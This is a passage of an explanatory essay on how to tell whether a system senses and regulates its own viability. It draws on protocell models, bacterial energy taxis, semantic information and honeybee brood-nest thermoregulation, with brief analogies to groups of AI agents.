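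The method changes what distance from a limit means, because a state may be far from every bound on its variables but so close to a mortality manifold that a small disturbance would change whether the system survives. Given enough time, random disturbances may carry any system across its limit, so McShaffrey and Beer suggest measuring expected lifespan in such cases. In early work with moderate noise, the sharp manifold became a band in which expected lifespan changed steeply.

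### How much of the limit belongs to the cell?

McShaffrey and Beer set the bounds of 0.1 and 20 themselves, and acknowledge this. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to avoid imposing limits, but *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) still lists their model among those with limits imposed from outside. For Beer and colleagues, a limit is intrinsic only if the individual emerges from some underlying medium and can fall apart back into it. The protocell is only a concentration that rises or falls, so it has no parts that could separate. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a single reaction of this kind is not enough to make a biological individual.

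The equation also does not determine when the cell dies. A decaying cell approaches A = 0 but never reaches it in a finite time. Barandiaran treats zero as death for simplicity and notes that a real cell would die much earlier, for example when it could no longer repair its membrane. Both sides are therefore partly right: the boundary between growth and decline follows from the cell's dynamics, but the modeller still decides what counts as the cell and when it has ceased to exist.

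Beer and colleagues also tried to derive viability limits, using the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern in this grid that keeps re-forming a little further along. They worked out which local changes the glider needs to re-form and used these to derive every arrangement of nearby squares that it can survive. Only about one in 790 of the arrangements that contain a glider allows it to last another step. No threshold separates the two groups, and an arrangement lies at the limit because the next step destroys the glider.

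Even this result depends on what counts as the glider's end. Beer and colleagues count any disruption of its organisation, and they point out that the limit would move if they allowed the glider to re-form immediately afterwards. The glider also has no access to some of the surrounding squares that determine whether it survives. Its limit is about as intrinsic as a limit in a simulation can be, but the glider cannot use that limit to regulate itself.

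Another approach starts from a state that everyone agrees is alive. Himeoka, Horiguchi and Kobayashi (2024), in *A theoretical basis for cell deaths*, define a cell as dead if no available control could return it to such a state. This definition is close to that of the terminal region, and for simple models of metabolism they can compute which states are dead. But the result depends on a working hypothesis about which state represents life. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, find that all existing frameworks for analysing viability, including their own, similarly depend on starting with a known set of living states.

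### From the model to real systems

Biologists usually have to rely on indicators, and an indicator may put the limit in the wrong place. McShaffrey and colleagues describe how researchers used to think a cell was bound to die once the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply much of its energy, became porous. Later experiments showed that a cell could recover if enough mitochondria survived to repopulate it, so the supposed point of no return was inside the precarious region. *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators* (Egbert and Pérez-Mercader, 2018) proposes using information theory to judge how well a measurable quantity tracks viability, which would at least let researchers compare indicators.

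The protocell has only one essential variable, but most real systems have many. With several variables, there may be separate viable regions and more than one way back to safety from the same precarious state. "The smallest change" is then ambiguous unless we can compare, say, a little more food with a little less heat. Barandiaran and Egbert offer no general way to find the normative field in such systems, and Barandiaran doubts that anyone could map it completely for a living organism. Groups add another problem because McShaffrey and Beer's method treats every combination of surviving members as a separate case. A group of twenty has more than a million combinations, although members that obey the same equations may allow some shortcuts.

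The protocell's organisation is also fixed, whereas organisms can change their own limits. An animal exposed to gradually increasing amounts of a poison may come to tolerate a dose that would once have killed it. A viability map made before the exposure would place the animal in the terminal region even though it was coping. The measurement also depends on the level of description. A body at a steady temperature is constantly replacing the heat it loses, but a less detailed description would place it in a viable region that requires no action. Anyone measuring distance from the limit, in an organism or in a collective of AI agents, therefore has to specify which processes they are taking for granted and check that those processes are still running.

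## How can sensing one's own condition be told from following a fixed rule?

An observer could map a system's normative field and find that the system's behaviour matches it, but still not know why. Barandiaran and Egbert say that a system like their protocell, which tracks food but not its own A, follows a norm "blindly". If they had changed the chemistry so that too much food burst the cell, it would still have swum toward the food.

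A blind rule works because something outside the system's present activity, such as natural selection or a designer, has fitted it to the circumstances. Suppose one robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger every forty minutes, and another returns when its battery gauge reads 20 per cent. With new batteries, the two may behave alike. When the batteries have aged and last only half an hour, the cleaner with the timer runs out of power before it returns. Neither machine has intrinsic norms, since their makers chose the rules to serve people who want clean floors. Adaptivity therefore requires sensing one's own condition, but such sensing is not enough for intrinsic norms.

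Barandiaran and Egbert suggest making the protocell's swimming depend on A, or on A and food together. They add that norms and behaviour can't be connected in this way if the modeller imposes the viability limit from outside. When the limit comes from the chemistry, A grows on one side of it and shrinks on the other, so a mechanism sensitive to A has a real change to respond to. If a modeller declares the cell dead below some value of A, nothing happens in the chemistry at that value. Their claim seems too strong as a claim about sensitivity, since the vacuum cleaner's battery gauge reads a real quantity even though the maker picked the 20 per cent threshold. It is more convincing as a claim about where the standard comes from, because the vacuum cleaner needs a stored number to determine when it acts and the cell might not.

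### Two ways for a bacterium to find food

Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals in the surroundings. One example is the swimming and tumbling of *E. coli*, on which the protocell's movement was based. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, a receptor, usually in the cell membrane, detects the chemical. It then sends a signal through a chain of proteins to the motors that turn the cell's flagella, the filaments it swims with. Metabolism builds this machinery, but the cell's current metabolic state does not affect the response. Similarly, the human tongue responds to an artificial sweetener much as it does to sugar.

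The biologist Julius Adler argued for this mechanism in 1969. He found that *E. coli* swam toward some chemicals it could not metabolise and ignored others that it metabolised extensively. Some mutants were no longer attracted to a chemical but could still metabolise it. He concluded that extensive metabolism of an attractant is "not required, or sufficient, for chemotaxis" (quoted in Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010, *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*). One of his examples is now in doubt. Adler saw no attraction to glycerol, which *E. coli* metabolises, but Igor Zhulin and collaborators later observed it at similar concentrations.

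In energy taxis, the cell responds to how a stimulus affects its energy supply. The review *Coupling metabolism and chemotaxis-dependent behaviours by energy taxis receptors* (Alexandre, 2010) concluded that the two kinds of behaviour differ only in their receptors. Bacteria that respire obtain energy by passing electrons from food along a chain of molecules to oxygen or a substitute. The *E. coli* receptor Aer carries a molecule, FAD, that gains or loses electrons as the state of this chain changes. Another receptor, Tsr, binds the amino acid serine directly but also seems to detect changes in the proton motive force, the electrical and chemical difference across the membrane that powers much of the cell's work.

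Bacteria can respond to the same stimulus by following a fixed rule or by sensing their own condition. *Bacillus subtilis* has a receptor that binds oxygen, and it seeks the highest oxygen concentration whatever it is feeding on. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* responds to the effect of oxygen on its metabolism and gathers where the concentration is low, at a level that depends on its food and growth conditions. In *E. coli*, some sugars work both ways, but Alexandre reports that sensing them through their effect on energy takes concentrations at least 100 times higher than detecting them with a receptor, since the energy supply changes only when there is enough sugar to feed on.

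Alexandre describes how to tell whether a cell is detecting a chemical or the chemical's benefits. A cell that swims toward a chemical it cannot metabolise is detecting the chemical itself, as is a mutant that still swims toward a food it has lost the ability to metabolise. Energy taxis is more likely if indigestible imitations do not attract the cell, if blocking the metabolism of a food stops it from attracting the cell, and if better foods attract the cell more strongly.

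### Imitation foods and blocked metabolism

*Campylobacter jejuni*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, shows why several of these tests are needed. For *Energy Taxis Drives Campylobacter jejuni toward the Most Favorable Conditions for Growth* (2009), Vegge, Brondsted and colleagues deleted five genes that probably encode receptors, and the mutants still responded to chemicals as the parent strain did. All the attractants were known to support growth, and better energy sources attracted the bacteria more strongly. Two chemicals that interfere with respiration, HQNO and sodium azide, inhibited the attraction. Vegge and colleagues concluded that energy taxis is the main way the species navigates.

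The link between attraction and food value is weak evidence for this conclusion, because natural selection could also have tuned receptors to the best foods. The inhibitors are better evidence because they change the cell's energy supply directly. But a cell short of energy might also fail to respond because it swims badly.

Some of the clearest experiments are on *A. brasilense*, a bacterium that colonises cereal roots. In *Energy Taxis Is the Dominant Behavior in Azospirillum brasilense*, Alexandre, Greer and Zhulin (2000) first confirmed the link between a chemical's food value and how strongly it attracts the bacterium. Cells doubled every 120 minutes on malate, which attracted them at 1 micromolar, and every 820 minutes on alanine, which attracted them only at about 1,000 micromolar. They then found that the bacterium was not attracted to maleate or sorbose, which resemble malate and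 fructose but which it cannot metabolise.

Soaking the cells in maleate for half an hour ended their attraction to malate but not to fructose, while sorbose ended their attraction to fructose but not to malate. This result is ambiguous, since a chemical that resembles an attractant might also block its receptor. The test with sodium fluoride is more convincing, because fluoride doesn't resemble fructose but still prevents the bacterium from growing on it, without affecting growth on malate. Treated cells swam normally and still responded to malate, but no longer to fructose.

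Another experiment changed the cells' reserves. After long growth in a rich medium, *A. brasilense* stores a compound called PHB, which it can later use for energy. Cells with these reserves did not respond to any attractant, even though they swam normally and still avoided repellents. Starved cells responded more strongly than usual. The same concentration of the same food could therefore attract one cell and not another, depending on their reserves.

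Alexandre and colleagues traced the signal to the electron transport chain by blocking the chain with myxothiazol. The cells began to reverse direction frequently, as they do when they meet a repellent. When the researchers added two chemicals that supply electrons beyond the block, the cells swam smoothly for about 27 seconds, as they would on meeting an attractant. The chemicals had no effect on cells whose chain was working normally. Mutants without one of the enzymes that pass electrons to oxygen also preferred a lower oxygen level, gathering about 40 per cent further from the air than normal cells did, so a change in the cells' metabolism had altered which surroundings they sought.

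### When both mechanisms are present

Later work on *Campylobacter* complicates the earlier conclusion. *The dCache Domain of the Chemoreceptor Tlp1 in Campylobacter jejuni* (Duan, 2023) reports that one of the bacterium's receptors binds formate directly and triggers movement toward it. Vegge and colleagues had identified formate as an attractant, and the gene for this receptor was among the five they had deleted. But other experiments support energy taxis in the same species. *Signal Balancing by the CetABC and CetZ Chemoreceptors Controls Energy Taxis* (Reuter and van Vliet, 2013) reports that the bacteria steered less well when the genes for two energy sensors, CetA and CetB, were inactivated. *Campylobacter jejuni uses energy taxis and a dehydrogenase enzyme for l-fucose chemotaxis* (Zhou, Garber and colleagues, 2023) found that attraction to the sugar L-fucose depends on an enzyme that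 metabolises it.

These findings are compatible if the bacterium uses both mechanisms. *Functional Annotation of Bacterial Signal Transduction Systems* describes a case in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* where energy taxis toward malate hid a separate response through a receptor. Researchers could see the receptor's effect only in a mutant that lacked the energy sensor. A part may therefore contribute to a behaviour even if deleting it leaves the behaviour unchanged.

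The same bacterium shows that a response can depend on need without being energy taxis. *P. aeruginosa* is strongly attracted to phosphate when it is scarce but does not swim toward it when it is plentiful. Phosphate suppresses production of the receptors that detect it, so the cell has more of them when it is short of phosphate. The receptors detect the chemical itself, so the cell follows a fixed rule from minute to minute, but over longer periods it changes how strongly it responds. An experiment lasting only a few minutes would miss this regulation.

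### Nutrients that neither the cell nor its ancestors have met

Unfamiliar chemicals should reveal the difference most clearly, because a receptor responds only to what it can bind, whereas a metabolism may respond to anything that helps or harms it. Egbert and colleagues modelled metabolism-based chemotaxis, in which the metabolism controls movement directly, without receptors. Each simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that uses surrounding material and energy to make more of itself, and that decays if supplies are short. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. Where resources are plentiful, the catalyst builds up and the cell tumbles almost on the spot. Elsewhere the catalyst declines, and the cell wanders until it reaches a better place.

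Egbert and colleagues released 100 of these cells at evenly spaced positions in a square world. The cells gathered around a source of food, but not if another usable food was already everywhere. When two foods were placed in different corners, adding a chemical that made one unusable caused the cells to leave it and keep gathering at the other. The cells also moved away from a metabolic poison. All four results resemble findings from real bacteria, although these cells had no receptors for any food or poison.

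In another trial, a resource was useless to the cells until they had picked up a second compound from a strip on the other side of the world. Cells that had wandered through the strip began to gather at the resource, which the others still passed through. Egbert and colleagues developed the model further, including in *Behavioral Metabolution* (2012), and designed a protocell that takes a new compound into its metabolism and becomes attracted to it. They argue that such a cell can respond suitably to conditions that neither it nor its ancestors have encountered. For example, two compounds might each be poisonous alone but nourishing together. The cell's metabolism would reflect the difference without extra machinery, but a cell that relied on receptors would need to evolve machinery for the combination.

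The models show that a simple metabolism can guide movement, but they don't show that real bacteria work this way. *E. coli* may have a natural counterpart, in which fumarate, a product of metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. When Egbert and colleagues published the model, however, nobody had tested whether this effect guides the cell to food.

The simulated cells also follow a fixed rule, to tumble more when there is more catalyst. Egbert and colleagues wrote it, and if they had reversed it, the cells would have left good places and stayed in bad ones. A cell that senses its own condition may therefore be as mechanical as one that doesn't, and the two differ in what their rules depend on. The simple version of the model doesn't fully meet Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, which requires a cell to behave differently when it is declining than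 when it is recovering. Its cells respond to the present amount of catalyst, so a declining cell and a recovering cell with the same amount are equally likely to tumble. Adding one more reactant to the network produced cells that climb gradients, which brings the model closer to responding to tendencies.

### Scrambling a system's information

Blocking a pathway requires the experimenter to know which pathway to block. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose an intervention that applies to any physical system. A system's state is usually correlated with its surroundings in many ways, most of which don't affect whether it persists. They define semantic information as the part of this correlation that the system needs to maintain its existence. To find it, an experimenter scrambles the correlation, leaves everything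 else unchanged, and compares how well the system persists with and without the scrambling.

One of their examples is a population of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where it is. If we move each bird to a random forest, there is still hidden food around it, but its memory no longer matches where the food is, so more of the birds will die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields has almost no effect on how soon they crumble. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean also makes little difference to its condition an hour later. The hurricane needs a flow of energy, but it does not use information about its particular surroundings to get that energy.

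The measure requires a number for how well a system has maintained itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which is highest when the system is almost certain to be in one of a few states and lowest when it could be in any of many. The value of the information over a period $\tau$ is

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}}(\tau) - V_{\text{scrambled}}(\tau), \qquad V(\tau) = \sum_x p_\tau(x)\log_2 p_\tau(x)$$

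where $p_\tau(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$ at the end of the period. As a simplified example, suppose a bird ends the year either in one living state or in one of eight equally likely states of decay. If 90 per cent of the birds normally survive, V is about −0.77 bits. If only half survive after scrambling, V is −2.5 bits, so the information was worth about 1.7 bits of viability. The value can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, and which would last longer if its information were scrambled.

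A separate quantity, the amount of semantic information, is the smallest amount of correlation that can be kept without any loss of viability. If a bird's memory holds five bits of information about the forest, but the bird needs only the three that locate its food, it has three bits of semantic information and an efficiency of 60 per cent. The bird has this stored information at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define another measure for information that a system picks up over time, as a swimming bacterium does.

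These results depend on where the researcher draws the system's boundary, which period they choose and what range of starting conditions they consider. For example, scrambling the memory of a bird that has just eaten may do it no harm within an hour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary and period that give the highest values, which might also help to locate agents in a physical system automatically. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of whether a system is alive. A system with very high entropy is unlikely to be in any small set of living states, but low entropy doesn't guarantee life, since a frozen corpse also changes very little.

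The measure's main limitation for identifying blind rules is that it concerns information about the surroundings. A bacterium that detects sugar with a receptor and swims toward it is using information that keeps it alive, so it would score well even if its own energy level had no effect on its behaviour. The measure separates such a bacterium from a hurricane, but not from a bacterium that uses energy taxis. To tell the two bacteria apart, we would have to scramble the link between a cell's condition and its behaviour, for instance by making each simulated cell swim according to another cell's internal state. Protocells that track only food would do as well as before, but those whose tumbling depends on their own catalyst would no longer stop in the right places.

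### What observation, intervention and inspection can establish

Di Paolo warned that we cannot tell whether a system is adaptive from its responses alone, and that we have to examine how it is organised. A long enough list of fixed rules could reproduce any finite record of good responses, including responses to danger. Behaviour can still be useful evidence, but how much it reveals depends on how the observer obtained it.

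Passive observation can show that a system's behaviour usually helps it survive, and it can provide evidence against adaptivity if the system repeatedly declines without responding. But it is a poor way to find out what a response depends on. In a bacterium's normal habitat, food and the cell's energy tend to rise together, so a cell that responds to food will behave much like one that responds to its own energy level.

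Experimenters can tell the two apart by intervening on the system. The PHB experiments changed the cell's reserves while the food outside stayed the same, and the sodium fluoride experiments made one food useless without removing it. Such experiments can show that a response depends on the system's condition, at least in the circumstances tested. Unfamiliar challenges are particularly useful because evolution or a designer is less likely to have supplied a rule for each one. The experimenter still has to check for side effects and for a second mechanism that might hide the first.

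But even a good set of interventions might not distinguish a bacterium from the vacuum cleaner with the battery gauge, because both respond to their own energy supply. The difference is in their internal organisation. The bacterium uses energy from its electron transport chain to build its receptors and flagella, which take it to places where the chain can keep running. The vacuum cleaner's battery powers the gauge but does not produce or repair it. Internal inspection can therefore show whether a sensor is part of the organisation it helps preserve, which no list of responses could.

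Inspection can mislead, and it is unlikely ever to be complete. *Campylobacter* has a protein called CetC that resembles the energy sensor CetB, and its gene can take over when the gene for CetB is missing. Reuter and van Vliet found that inactivating the gene for CetC alone did not affect steering, so inspection alone could wrongly suggest that CetC normally guides the cell's movement. *E. coli* is the most studied species in this field, but Shah, Xu and Sourjik (2025), in *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides*, still found a new class of chemicals to which it responds. Failing to find a sensor for a system's own condition is therefore weak evidence that the system cannot sense it, unless someone has also changed that condition and seen no response.

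## Can a group regulate its own survival, as distinct from its members?

A bacterium's energy sensor is part of the cell whose energy it measures, so there is little doubt that it serves that cell. In a beehive or a company, the sensors belong to the members, who may have their own survival to look after. Before we can say that a group corrects its own decline, we need to know what the group's survival consists of apart from its members' survival.

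### Norms without metabolism

Di Paolo used living cells as his main example, but he allowed that values could also arise from other processes that sustain themselves and can come to an end, such as habits. Acting on a habit makes a person more likely to repeat it, and the habit fades if they stop for long enough. A cigarette helps keep a smoker's habit going but damages their lungs, so it is good by the habit's standard and bad by the living body's. Both standards apply because the habit and the living body each depend on what the smoker does.

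Barandiaran and colleagues define agency just as generally, identifying an individual by how its processes depend on one another. Each process must depend on at least one other in the network, support at least one other, and tend to run down in isolation. Several such networks may share the same material. When a system acts for itself, the identity at risk must be its own. A hungry ant's search for food is therefore evidence of the ant's norms. Evidence of a colony's norms would have to include a threat to the colony's organisation and a correction that comes from the colony.

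### Groups of agents and groups that are agents

In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) apply this definition to groups and distinguish three arrangements that are easy to confuse.

| Term | Are the parts agents? | Is the whole an agent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent system | Yes | No | A flock of birds |
| Multi-system agent | No | Yes | An agent that emerges from simple programs |
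| Multi-agent agent | Yes | Yes | An ant colony |

Stapleton and Froese count only the multi-agent agent, an agent made up of other agents, as a collective agent. Computer scientists use "multi-agent system" more loosely, for any set of programs that have their own functions and communicate. Stapleton and Froese think that neither these programs nor the systems they form are agents, because people decide where each program begins and ends and what counts as its success. They do not rule out an artificial group agent, but its designers would have to make the programs interact in ways that create the conditions in which a new agent could emerge. In 2015 they thought nobody had achieved this. Such an agent would be a multi-system agent, which they do not consider a genuine collective agent.

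That shortfall matters less for whether a group can regulate its own survival, because a group of language models might have norms even if no single model has any, just as a cell has norms that its molecules lack.

### Does a flock have anything to regulate?

In 1987, Craig Reynolds simulated lifelike flocks by giving each bird three rules: avoid collisions, match the velocity of your neighbours, and stay near the centre of the flock. Stapleton and Froese accept that such a flock may form itself as a unit and that much of its movement comes from within, but they deny that it has norms. The flock exists exactly when its members follow the three rules, so its survival has no degrees. To regulate itself, it would have to change its internal dynamics, but these consist only of the three rules, and changing the rules would end the flocking.

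This argument moves too quickly from fixed rules to a fixed condition. The chemistry of Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell never changes either, but the cell can be safe, in decline or beyond help, depending on its concentration of A. A flock's spacing can vary in a similar way. Consider a simplified flock of two birds, and let g be the amount by which the gap between them exceeds its usual width. Suppose the rule about staying close pulls them together in proportion to g, and the rule about matching velocity opposes their separation in proportion to its speed. Then

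$$\frac{d^2g}{dt^2} = -kg - c\,\frac{dg}{dt}$$

Let k and c both be 1, in units of metres and seconds, and let the gap be 2 metres too wide. If the birds are separating at 1 metre per second, they accelerate back toward each other at 3 metres per second squared. If they are already closing at that speed, the acceleration is only 1 metre per second squared. The response is stronger when the tendency is dangerous, which is the kind of difference Di Paolo's definition requires. If the birds can't see each other beyond 10 metres, a strong enough gust will still separate them permanently. Some states of the flock are therefore safer than others, though the rules are the same in all.

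Adjustable rules weaken the argument further. Birds that fly closer together when a hawk approaches are strengthening one of the rules without abolishing it.

Stapleton and Froese may still be right about flocks, for a different reason. Suppose the hawk splits a flock of 200 into two flocks of 100. Every bird still has neighbours to follow, and neither half looks for the other. The rules regulate the spacing between neighbours but don't respond to whether the flock is still whole. To regulate its own unity, the flock would need some response to being split. For instance, the birds might call more often as the flock thinned out and turn toward distant calls.

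### Insect colonies

Stapleton and Froese find a much better case in the colonies of ants, termites and some bees. The members specialise so heavily that they cannot survive alone. Chemical markers distinguish them from outsiders, and guards at the entrance keep outsiders out. Unlike a flock, a colony also produces its own new members. It has properties that no single insect has, such as its food reserves and internal temperature. The insects' behaviour produces these properties and changes in response to them, which tends to keep the colony viable.

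They regard the colony as an intermediate case because only behaviour holds it together. For example, a colony moves to a new nest only because each ant walks there. A human body is more tightly integrated, perhaps so tightly that its cells no longer count as agents.

Biologists have measured one of these colony properties, the temperature of the brood nest, in detail. Honeybees keep this nest, where their young develop, between 32 and 36°C. *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat* (Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues, 2021) associates this range with fast and constant development. Pupae that spend too long below 32°C often have shrivelled wings and legs, according to *Honeybee Colony Thermoregulation*, and the adults may have defects of the nervous system and behaviour. Long periods above 36°C can also deform or kill the brood. The brood produces too little heat to keep itself warm and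 cannot regulate its temperature, so the workers have to do it.

*Drone and Worker Brood Microclimates Are Regulated Differentially in Honey Bees* describes how workers control the temperature of the nest. They heat it by tensing their thorax muscles and pressing their warm bodies against the brood cells. They cool it by fanning their wings and spreading water or diluted nectar, which evaporates.

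The bees do this work without a leader. The usual explanation is that each worker begins a task when the stimulus passes her own threshold. Suppose a colony has 100 potential fanners. If they all start at 35.5°C, a tiny rise past that temperature makes all 100 fan, and the nest may become too cold. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 34.5 and 36.5°C, about 50 fan at 35.5°C and five more join for each further tenth of a degree. The colony's cooling effort then grows in proportion to the excess heat, although each bee only starts or stops fanning.

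A queen normally mates with many males, so her workers have different fathers and tend to have different thresholds. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) tested the explanation by comparing two groups of four colonies of similar size. In one group, each queen had been inseminated with the sperm of one male. In the other, the queens had mated naturally. Over four weeks, both groups had a mean brood temperature of 35°C, but the temperature ranged from 33.8 to 36.2°C in the genetically uniform colonies and only from 34.6 to 35.4°C in the diverse ones. These figures come from Jones (2005), *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest*, a Dutch version of the study for beekeepers.

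When the researchers heated the air around the hives to 40°C for an hour, fluctuations in the uniform colonies were almost four times as large as in the diverse ones. In a third experiment, they used two colonies whose queens had each received sperm from five males. They raised the surrounding temperature from 25 to 40°C, collected bees that were fanning at the entrance, and identified their fathers from DNA. In one colony, the daughters of two males did much of the fanning while those of two others did very little. In the other, the differences were smaller. Jones notes that bees not fanning at the entrance might have been cooling the nest in other ways, but the result still shows that workers with different fathers contribute differently. *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*, by Graham, Myerscough and Jones, reproduced the general pattern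 in simulations where thresholds varied among workers.

This difference in stability appears only in the variation of a group variable, a quantity that describes the condition of the group as a whole. Measuring how well one worker keeps herself alive would not reveal it, and neither would the average temperature, which was the same in both groups. Evidence for group regulation has to concern a group variable.

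### Sensing without a central monitor

Adaptivity requires sensitivity to tendencies as well as present states. Cook (2016) tested whether bees fan differently when the temperature rises at different rates. Knoss (2016), in *Honeybees regulate hive temp better in groups*, reports that bees reacted sooner to rapid heating than to gradual heating, but only in groups of ten, so testing single bees would have missed this sensitivity. Earlier work covered in Scientific American's *Cooling down in honeybees is affected by what others are doing* had found that bees in larger groups also begin fanning at lower temperatures. Foragers, the bees that collect food, did not show this effect, so being in a group does not affect all workers alike.

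The colony also regulates temperature less strictly when less depends on it. Stabentheiner and colleagues report that colonies without brood are cooler and vary much more in temperature. This resembles the experiments on *Azospirillum*, in which a cell's response to food depended on its reserves. But it is weaker evidence, because workers might simply respond to cues from the brood, without any process registering how losing the brood would affect the colony.

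Each bee's threshold may be as fixed as a thermostat's setting. But the colony's pupae grow into the workers that regulate its temperature, and pupae that get too cold may become workers with defective behaviour. A colony that regulates its brood temperature badly therefore risks producing worse regulators. Unlike office heating, the colony's temperature regulation helps maintain the organisation that produces its regulators.

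Barandiaran and colleagues go further, arguing that regulation must arise from the system as a whole and cannot be the work of a central controller. They reason that a part that applies a fixed norm regardless of the system's state and organisation acts on the system from outside, even if it is physically inside. This is persuasive for a program that restarts AI agents whenever fewer than five are running, but it does not seem to exclude every specialised regulator. An animal's nervous system, for example, regulates the rest of the body while also depending on that body and changing with it. The honeybee example shows that a group can regulate itself without a central monitor, which leaves open whether a group with one can do so too.

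Brood temperature also has a limited connection with the colony's survival, since a few hours at 37°C may harm some pupae without ending the colony. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such cases, because a system may avert a more serious danger by responding to an imbalance that does not threaten it directly. The experiments on brood temperature are therefore good evidence that a colony regulates something it needs, but they do not show where the colony's own viability limit is.

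### Are the bees protecting the colony or themselves?

A bee that fans in a hot hive also cools herself. Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025), in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, suggest that such self-protection may explain response thresholds, with the workers most vulnerable to a stress acting against it first. Physiological damage might trigger or strengthen the response, or evolution might have linked vulnerability to an early response that prevents damage.

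To test the idea, Herman and colleagues blew air at 45°C into two hives. The temperature inside rose from 29 to 34°C in four and a half minutes, when the first bees began fanning. The researchers collected 42 fanners and 41 other bees from near the entrance, kept them overnight, and put them in tubes in a water bath at 48°C. The fanners died sooner on average. The researchers call the result preliminary, partly because they knew the ages of few of the bees, and they cannot completely exclude the possibility that fanning itself made the bees less tolerant of heat.

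Even if workers fan to relieve their own heat stress, the colony's regulation is still real. The same act may also stabilise the brood nest, and natural selection may have favoured colonies in which the two effects coincide. But a single act would not show whether regulation occurs at the level of the worker or the colony. The workers' own discomfort cannot easily explain why a colony keeps a steadier temperature when it has brood. A more direct test would be to warm the brood while keeping the workers cool. If the workers still fanned, they would be responding to the brood's condition or to signals from it, and not only to their own condition.

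### When members and groups conflict

A group's survival is easiest to distinguish from its members' survival when the two conflict. Cancer cells multiply and may thrive for months, but they can destroy the body they depend on. Other cells die when the body signals them to, through a process called apoptosis, and the body benefits. When an ant colony is attacked, workers die defending it. If we judged how well a group was doing by counting its surviving members, we would overrate a body in the early stages of cancer and underrate a colony that was defending itself successfully.

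Counting the AI agents still running can also be a misleading way to judge whether their group has survived. Ten agents might share a memory but have separate budgets, so that answering one another costs each of them money. If they all stop answering to last longer, all ten may still be running next month, but they will no longer be working as a group. If one agent instead spends the last of its budget repairing the shared memory, the other nine can still function as a group. An observer who counted only running agents would prefer the first outcome.

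Behaviour that appears to preserve a group may be a side effect of its members protecting themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1971 that animals bunch together because each one is trying to put others between itself and a predator. This makes the herd more compact even if no animal is responding to the herd's cohesion. To find out whether something regulates the group, an experimenter would have to threaten the group without threatening its members, or create a situation in which helping the group harms the member that does it. Even then, a member's willingness to accept that harm would not show that the group is regulated, since a soldier may die for a regiment that is doing nothing to correct its own decline.

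Stapleton and Froese ask whether a body takes away the agency of the cells it constrains. They suggest that the conflict partly results from looking at both levels at once. From a cell's perspective, the body is a restrictive environment in which the cell can still regulate itself. They also treat agency as a matter of degree and warn that it may be visible only over a certain period. A plant, for example, hardly seems to act until we watch it on speeded-up film. In a bee colony, a minute may be enough to see a bee start fanning, but it took weeks of measurements to show how stable the brood nest was.

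Tighter integration can also harm the members. Stapleton and Froese note that human institutions such as countries and courts outlast the people in them and may have norms of their own. They think that making a society more like a single agent would significantly reduce personal liberty. Evidence that a group maintains itself well is therefore not evidence that it is good for its members.

### What makes a group an individual?

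A group can regulate its own survival only if it exists as a unit distinct from its members. Enactive theorists usually use two conditions to identify such a unit. A network is operationally closed if its processes sustain one another, and precarious if each process would stop or run down without the support of the rest. Two neighbours clearing snow from a shared drive do not meet these conditions, because either could carry on alone. A restaurant is a better candidate, because the cooks need the waiters' orders, the waiters need meals to serve, and the takings pay for both. The restaurant could also continue even if every employee were replaced over ten years. It needs customers too, but it does not sustain them, so they belong to its environment.

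These conditions do not require the members to be alive, to know the group's purpose or to intend anything together, so machines could fill some of the roles. The conditions also admit groups that last only an hour, such as a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. Each person can pass a bucket only while the others do the same, and the line fails if somebody leaves a gap. If the others move closer together to close the gap, the line is also regulating itself, but if they stand still and the water stops, the line was an individual by this standard without being adaptive.

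Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some human groups are autonomous agents even though no group is alive as a whole. Part of her argument is that people, unlike cells in a body, can learn how their group is doing and change their behaviour accordingly. A human group can therefore regulate itself through its members' understanding of the group as well as through local responses like those of the bees.

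The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members the way a cell produces its molecules. People are born and fed through other processes, can leave, and may belong to several groups, so it is hard to see how they could form a group's boundary. Niklas Luhmann avoids this problem by treating communications as the components of a social system. One communication leads to another, and the system determines what counts as a communication within it. Mingers replies that this does not explain how people's interactions produce the communications. Both points seem right. Luhmann identifies something that a group might plausibly produce, but communications cannot continue without speakers, and a full account of the group has to include whatever keeps them speaking.

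Tomczyk also gives examples of norms that belong to groups. One, from the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass, is a queue, which has a power to make people wait their turn that no individual in it has. This shows that relations between people can affect what each of them does, but it is less convincing as an example of a norm that a group generates for itself, because people arrive already knowing how to queue, much as language models bring conventions from their training. She also holds that people who deliberately form a group do so to promote some value, and that the resulting norms are the group's own. But a value chosen by the founders begins as a derived norm, and building the group around it does not change that.

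Observers have some freedom in where they draw a group's boundary. Tomczyk discusses Fred Cummins's argument about the kitten warmed by its mother. If we count the feline family as one system, the source of the movement that warms the kitten is inside it. On this view, we could turn outside help into self-regulation just by including the helper in the group. The dependence conditions limit this freedom. The kitten needs its mother's warmth, but the mother can survive without the kitten, so the dependence is not mutual. Likewise, counting an operator who rescues a failing group of AI agents as part of that group would be justified only if the operator's activity also depended on the agents.

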